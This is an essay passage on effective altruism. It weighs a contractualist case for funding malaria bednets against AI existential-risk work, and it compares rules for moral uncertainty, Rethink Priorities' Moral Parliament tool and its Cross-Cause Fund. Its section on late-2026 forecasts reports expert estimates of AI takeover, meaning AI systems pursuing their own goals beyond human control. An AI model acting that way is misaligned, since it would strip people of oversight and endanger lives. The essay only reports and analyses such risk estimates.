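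Fischer told Michael that these were the probabilities that matter. He was pessimistic about our ability to reduce AI risk, so he expected the comparison to favour AMF. He added that if work on existential risk sometimes makes things worse, even mild risk aversion would strengthen the case for AMF. Michael had pointed out that AI work can match the 15-point benchmark only if the risk is at least 15% and most of it is avoidable, yet people who think catastrophe very likely tend to be pessimistic about preventing it.

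### Estimates from late 2026

Forecasts have changed a great deal since 2023, but many of them are about when advanced AI will arrive, not how likely it is to kill anyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

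Other forecasters expect this to take longer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the update, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Most people alive today would live to be affected even if it came that late, so the essay's first reason for doubt is now weak.

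Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discussed the probability of AI takeover in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. He called the chance of one within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. When Patel asked about the next 6 to 12 months in an interview a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three, so he evidently does not assume that its arrival would mean takeover.

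Christiano also does not equate takeover with extinction. Wells reports that he thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, but he also described a version in which people survive and lose control of their future. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This ranks AI accidents above other causes of death, but it does not give a probability that everyone dies.

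For a contractualist considering people alive today, each person's claim depends on their own chance of dying, so a catastrophe that kills half of humanity matters half as much to each person as one that kills everybody. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and half of all people would die in one. Each person then faces a 5% risk, and a donor would have to remove 12% of it to match the 0.6-percentage-point reduction from a bednet. In 2023, anyone who put the risk below 0.6% could rule out matching a bednet. Christiano's estimates make it possible, but it would still be very hard for a single grant to achieve.

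A donor can usually change only the chance that somebody else acts. Suppose a slowdown by the leading companies would remove the whole 5-point risk. A grant would have to raise the chance of that slowdown by 12 percentage points to match the bednet. If it raised the chance by 0.2 percentage points, it would lower each person's risk by one basis point, the figure the essay assumed.

Christiano's remarks suggest how hard this would be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admitted that few people share his view. Patel adds that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. So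 the danger looks much greater than most of the 2023 estimates suggested, but Fischer's pessimism about reducing it is still a serious reason for a small donor to prefer bednets. It is a weaker reason for a foundation that could fund enough work to affect what companies and governments do.

### Fates worse than death, and very long lives

The comparison so far treats a death from AI as about as bad for the person who dies as a death from malaria, but some outcomes could be much worse. Rethink Priorities compares two people, A and B. You could cut A's risk of being tortured for 50 years and then killed from 0.0002 to 0.0001, or cut B's risk of dying now from 0.2 to 0.1. B's risk would fall by 1,000 times as much, but Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that A has the stronger claim. If expected value alone determines the strength of claims, A's is stronger when the torture is more than 1,000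 times as bad as B's death. A version of the theory that gives extra weight to people with very poor prospects could also favour A.

A's risk falls by one basis point, so a very small reduction can beat a large one if the harm is bad enough. Rethink Priorities resists applying this to AI systems that might torture people. The scenario requires a particular kind of misaligned AI that also has great power and the ability to inflict extreme suffering, so its probability may be far below A's. Contractualists may also be entitled to ignore extremely small probabilities, because they aim to justify themselves to other people rather than to satisfy the axioms of a decision theory. It would be hard to justify to a child with malaria spending the money on slightly reducing an already minute risk of future torture. That seems right about minute risks, but the essay does not say how small a risk must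 be before we may ignore it. Fischer conceded on the forum that the essay should not dissuade people who think such outcomes likely enough from working to prevent them.

Some people already face fates worse than death. Michael suggested work against human trafficking, help for prisoners facing torture, and better treatment for cluster headaches, which are excruciatingly painful. These people are alive and sometimes identifiable, so a contractualist need not heavily discount their claims for improbability. Helping them might take priority over providing bednets, without any argument about AI.

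Very long lives could reverse the ranking in another way. Michael wondered whether AI might help cure ageing, or copy human minds onto computers, so that people alive now could live for thousands of years. A death from AI would then take far more years from its victim, but so would a death from malaria, and the comparison between nets and extinction prevention need not change. The ranking changes for work that makes such long lives more likely. A net with a 0.6% chance of preventing a death that would take away 60 years of life gives its recipient about 0.36 years in expectation. Raising the same person's chance of an extra 5,000 years by 0.01 percentage points gives 0.5 years. But if anyone who survives already has a 1% chance of living that long, the net's benefit rises to about 0.66 years and is again the larger of the two.

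Michael doubted that people value such distant years nearly as much as the present. Most people seem to discount their own future welfare, and a donor who overrides that preference is being paternalistic. Counting only those who do not discount would favour an unusual and perhaps wealthier minority. Michael also noted that some people could die because of an AI pause if faster progress would have produced a cure in time. They would have a complaint against the pause, which a contractualist would have to compare with the complaints of the people it would protect.

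## What uncertainty between moral theories implies for funding AI safety

Fischer assumed that most readers of the contractualism essay would be skeptical of the theory. He explained on the EA Forum that he was defending the conditional in the title, not contractualism itself, and that he worried more about whether contractualism favors AMF than about whether it is true. He also argued that anyone who gives some credence to views of this kind, even a skeptic, should think that existential-risk work probably shouldn't get 100% of resources.

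Written out, the inference is:

1. You have some credence in contractualism.
2. If contractualism is true, you should fund bednets rather than existential-risk work.
3. Therefore, you probably should not give everything to existential-risk work.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because they don't include a rule for combining theories that disagree. A driver who is 90% sure that the left fork leads home takes the left fork. A donor, unlike the driver, can split their money between the options, but they still need a reason to do so. Rethink Priorities' introduction to the series concludes more cautiously that credence in contractualism should make us less confident that the act with the highest expected value is the best one. That does follow, but a donor can become less confident in an option and still give it all their money.

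Fischer's conclusion is easiest to defend when it applies to the resources of the effective altruism movement as a whole, rather than to each donor's. If other donors already give bednets as much as a contractualist minority could ask for, one more donor can give everything to AI safety, and the share of the movement's money going to AI safety will still be far below 100%.

### One gift under four rules

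Suppose a donor with $100,000 has 90% credence in total utilitarianism, which counts future people's welfare, and 10% in contractualism. Suppose also that utilitarianism favors AI safety and contractualism favors bednets.

Under a rule called My Favorite Theory, the donor does whatever the most probable theory recommends. The whole $100,000 goes to AI safety, and still would if the donor were only 51% confident in utilitarianism.

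A moral marketplace divides the budget among moral theories in proportion to the donor's credence in each, and each share is spent as that theory recommends, so $10,000 goes to bednets. This rule fits Fischer's inference best, because any credence in contractualism is enough to direct some money to bednets.

Nash bargaining treats the theories as negotiators. It chooses the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal, with each gain raised to the power of the donor's credence. Let *x* be the share that goes to AI safety. If each side cares only about its own cause, and no deal means no grants, the donor maximizes

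*x*^0.9 × (1 − *x*)^0.1

and the answer is *x* = 0.9, the same as in the marketplace. But contractualists have some reason to value AI safety too, since it protects people alive today. If they value a dollar for AI safety at 5% of a dollar for bednets, its share rises to about 95%. At 10%, AI safety gets everything.

The result changes if the negotiators can fall back on the marketplace split. The contractualist would then refuse to give up the $10,000 for nothing, and the two sides would leave the 90/10 split only for an allocation both preferred. For example, if a pandemic project is 95% as good as AI safety for the utilitarian and half as good as bednets for the contractualist, both would rather spend the whole budget on it than keep the marketplace split.

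The fourth rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, treats moral theories the way expected value treats outcomes. The donor multiplies each theory's valuation of an option by their credence in the theory, then adds up the results. AI safety wins if

0.9 × *U* > 0.1 × *C*

where *U* is how much better AI safety is according to utilitarianism and *C* is how much better bednets are according to contractualism. So bednets win only if *C* is more than nine times *U*, and the theories themselves don't tell us how to put *U* and *C* on the same scale.

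One option is to assume that as much is at stake under each theory, so that *U* equals *C*. AI safety then wins by nine to one. Another is to choose a case where the theories agree, such as saving a child at trivial sacrifice, and count it as one unit for both. If the gift would save 20 lives through bednets or 1,000 in expectation through AI safety, *U* is 980 and *C* is perhaps 20, so AI safety wins by 882 to 2. On this scale, it would win even if the donor were 90% confident in contractualism. But if wronging one person is worse than any loss of welfare, *C* is infinite, and the whole gift should go to bednets if the donor has any credence in contractualism.

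A forum user named Jack relied on this rule when responding to the whole series in November 2023. Jack had more credence in maximizing expected value than in any alternative, and reasoned that if existential-risk work is hugely valuable on that view, it will outweigh everything else. Jack also thought that spending a billion dollars on one person like Mary was close to the opposite of what effective altruism stands for.

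The reports that did affect Jack's confidence questioned how valuable existential-risk work is. They suggested that its value is astronomical only under a few conditions, such as very fast growth in the value of the future and interventions with lasting effects. Jack therefore wanted research into interventions that might avoid this problem, for example by influencing who first develops human-level AI, if that would permanently fix humanity's course. Jack planned to keep recommending existential-risk work, though with "a bit more trepidation".

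Fischer's inference therefore holds in a marketplace and in some forms of bargaining. It fails under My Favorite Theory, and it usually fails under expected choiceworthiness for a donor this confident in utilitarianism. Even where it holds, the donor in the example gives 90% of the money to AI safety.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

In 2024 Rethink Priorities released software for comparing such rules. It represents moral uncertainty as a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to the user's credence in it. Each delegate's worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of numbers from 0 to 1 for how much importance it gives to things like animals, future people, the prevention of harm, and justice. The delegates consider 19 invented projects, each with a scale (how much good it would do if it succeeded and the user valued everything it did) and probabilities of succeeding,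 achieving nothing, or backfiring. The software uses these numbers to score every project for every worldview, then applies whichever rule the user has chosen.

Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to represent effective altruists, using a 2019 survey of the movement. About 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those cared only about reducing suffering. The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. The delegates stayed the same while the rule changed:

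| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Catastrophic-risk projects |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | AI safety and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

Ranked-choice voting always picks a single winner because delegates vote on projects instead of budgets, so this difference from the other methods is less informative than the rest. A donor with one set of beliefs gets different answers about whether moral uncertainty favors funding AI safety, depending on the method used to combine worldviews. Rethink Priorities accepts this and says that uncertainty about worldviews leads to uncertainty about how to combine them.

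The results also depended on assumptions about the projects. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. At its default scale, more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, it did poorly under all three rules that Rethink Priorities tried with an equal number of delegates for each worldview. At ten times that scale, it did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting. The change did not persuade delegates who care only about people alive now, because a bigger future does not matter to them.

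Rethink Priorities' account of the tool mentions Kantianism, egalitarianism and several kinds of consequentialism, but not contractualism. Users can add worldviews, but contractualism would be hard to represent because a project's score depends on its total effect and on which groups benefit, whereas a contractualist needs to know how much the project does for each individual. Rethink Priorities acknowledges a broader version of this problem, warning that deontologists may care more about what is permissible than about how much value an act produces, and may not behave like consequentialists in a parliament. So when the model spreads money across causes, it does so because other views disagree, which does not directly support giving contractualism a share.

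### How much confidence is enough

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford, then co-CEOs of Rethink Priorities, ended the 2023 series with a post about the organization's own decisions. They compared doing good to gambling in a casino without knowing the rules. They recommended looking for options that are good under several plausible sets of rules, and suggested that when no such options exist, it may make sense to divide resources in proportion to the different reasonable approaches. Dividing resources this way is close to a moral marketplace, and the suggestion is the closest the series comes to the premise missing from Fischer's argument.

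Davis and Wildeford also thought that a donor would need unreasonably high confidence in one decision theory, "possibly >90%", before uncertainty about the others stopped affecting what to do. They were comparing decision theories rather than moral theories, namely expected value maximization, a version of it that treats very small probabilities as zero, and two theories that allow for risk aversion. In one of their examples, someone is 70% confident in expected value maximization and, if that is wrong, 70% confident in the version that ignores tiny probabilities. This person's credences are therefore 70% in the first, 21% in the second and 9% in everything else, and the theories often disagree about what to do.

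The threshold doesn't apply directly to the donor in the example, who is exactly 90% confident in utilitarianism. Even for decision theories, it depends on how we combine them. Under My Favorite Theory, 70% confidence would be more than enough. Davis and Wildeford recognized this in a footnote, where they considered the reply that the right rule for combining theories might heavily favor expected value anyway. They thought nobody knew enough to assume so.

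### Does contractualism deserve a tenth of the vote?

Jakob, the commenter who was writing a paper on limited aggregation, raised the statistical lives problem, and Fischer replied that every moral theory has horrible problems. Fischer also saw the essay as complementing Curran's ex post argument, since together they imply that a contractualist would not put existential risk first on either version of contractualism.

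Fischer's reply is a good answer to someone who is unsure which version is right, but it did not persuade Jakob, who still thought the ex ante view deserves negligible weight at most. He agreed that an ideal analysis of moral uncertainty would include it, but feared that in practice people would give it too much weight, which he thought would be worse than leaving it out for now. He didn't think the ex post view was much better, and believed that the more plausible ways of limiting aggregation are compatible with existential-risk work. A donor who agrees with Jakob should divide the 10% among the different versions. If the donor gives only three of those ten points to versions that favor bednets, a marketplace would give bednets $3,000 instead of $10,000.

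And the money might not go to bednets at all. In a footnote to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill observe that distributing bednets may itself give a very large number of people a very small benefit each, since it takes many hundreds of nets to save one life. They think that ex ante views which reject aggregation would favor something like cash transfers to people chosen in advance. If they are right, Fischer's conclusion about existential risk could hold even if his conclusion about AMF does not.

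A further difficulty is that contractualism covers only what we owe each other. A donor who thinks that morality includes more than this, and that these duties do not take precedence over the rest, could find that contractualism gives no further guidance once they have given enough to satisfy the duties. Its delegates would then have no reason to object if the rest of the money went to AI safety. The amount left depends on how demanding the duties are, which Fischer's argument does not establish.

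### Can large stakes override other duties?

Greaves and MacAskill argue for longtermist conclusions without settling which moral theory is true. Their stakes-sensitivity argument starts from the claim that the best options for the far future are enormously better overall than the best options for the near future. They say that when so much is at stake, the considerations that would normally permit or require us to do less than the best tend to be outweighed, so we ought to choose what is best for the far future. Their example is Britain in the Second World War, when people had to accept separation from their families and serious danger because the stakes were so high.

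If this is right, even a contractualist should often fund AI safety, and the donor has little disagreement left to resolve. But a contractualist can reply, as Greaves and MacAskill anticipate, that the stakes are enormous only if we add up tiny benefits to a vast number of people, and that such benefits do not add up to a strong reason. A commenter on the forum credited the philosopher Andreas Mogensen with a similar suggestion, that an outcome can be far better overall and still give us only a weak reason to bring it about. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* covers the other part of the debate, which concerns people whose existence depends on what we do.

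Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reply would also excuse people from some ordinary duties. One person who fights in a war, votes, joins an important protest or cuts their carbon emissions makes only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects, yet people clearly ought to do at least some of these things. A contractualist could explain this by assessing principles instead of single acts, since a principle that let everybody stay at home would leave each person in serious danger. But the same may be true of a principle that let every donor ignore AI. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that any explanation of the ordinary cases will also support their conclusion. They may be right about dangers that threaten people alive today, but this is less clear for the far future, where the affected people might never exist.

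*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the EA Forum, defends the argument against the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that our duty to help others is limited and need not require us to do the most good. In the post's example, you can press one button to save a drowning person or another to support the arts. Some people may think you can choose the arts, but nobody should think so if the first button would prevent a genocide. This is convincing against Unruh's view but much less so against contractualism, because each victim of a genocide has an extremely strong claim that alone outweighs a love of the arts. In the choice between AI safety and bednets, by contrast, people have strong claims to the bednets even though bednets do less total good.

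The post also argues that a good person will care about doing more good than duty requires. A contractualist can agree, as long as the extra good does not come at the expense of someone with a stronger claim.

Large stakes can also affect a donor's choice through uncertainty between moral theories. A donor may agree that contractualists are right to ignore the total benefit if their theory is true, but still let the total decide because they think utilitarianism is probably true. Expected choiceworthiness works this way. Contractualists don't have to concede anything, but the donor must accept that rule and a way of comparing stakes between theories.

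### What became of the approach

Rethink Priorities has since made the parliament customizable and published versions for healthcare budgets, GiveWell's charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism. Its *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025) listed $825,000 of additional work on comparing causes. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds, including one for AI safety and one that supports GiveWell's global health grants. Like Fischer, but on a broader basis, Rethink Priorities (2026) was "highly skeptical" in the announcement that donors should concentrate everything on one cause, because doing so requires extremely high confidence in one's moral judgments.

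The fund divides money using 14 worldviews and several rules for combining them. It launched with nine rules, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six. Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to each rule, works out the allocation each would produce and takes the weighted average. Fischer could use this averaging as a version of the missing premise. Suppose the donor in the earlier example gave equal credence to four rules. Bednets would get 0% under My Favorite Theory, 10% under the marketplace, 10% under bargaining with the marketplace as a fallback, and 0% under expected choiceworthiness with equal stakes, or 5% on average. A donor with any credence in contractualism would then give some money to bednets, as long as they also had some credence in a rule that divides the money. But averaging is itself a rule, and someone who trusts only expected choiceworthiness has no reason to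 adopt it.

A higher estimate of the danger from AI does not automatically lead to more funding for AI safety. The model cut the estimated value of everything except AI safety work by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes other work irrelevant. Davis told a reader that this figure came from informal conversations and his own judgment. Raising it to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety, partly because work that is unlikely to succeed still rates poorly under cautious worldviews.

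Contractualism has no visible role in the fund. Rethink Priorities' description of the model mentions deontology but not contractualism, and says the model's versions of non-consequentialist theories are proxies for what those theories would recommend. The model has to add up effects across people and give each option a single number, which contractualists object to. Rethink Priorities plans to add virtue ethics and the capabilities approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be. It also plans to test how much the results depend on the model's assumptions.

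Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, which applies the wider approach, distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, some of it to AI safety. There is no public evidence that any funder has changed its AI safety giving because of the contractualism essay. Donations to the fund are weak evidence that these ideas change how people give, because Rethink Priorities recommends it to people who already want to support several causes and warns that it may not suit anyone committed to a single ethical view.
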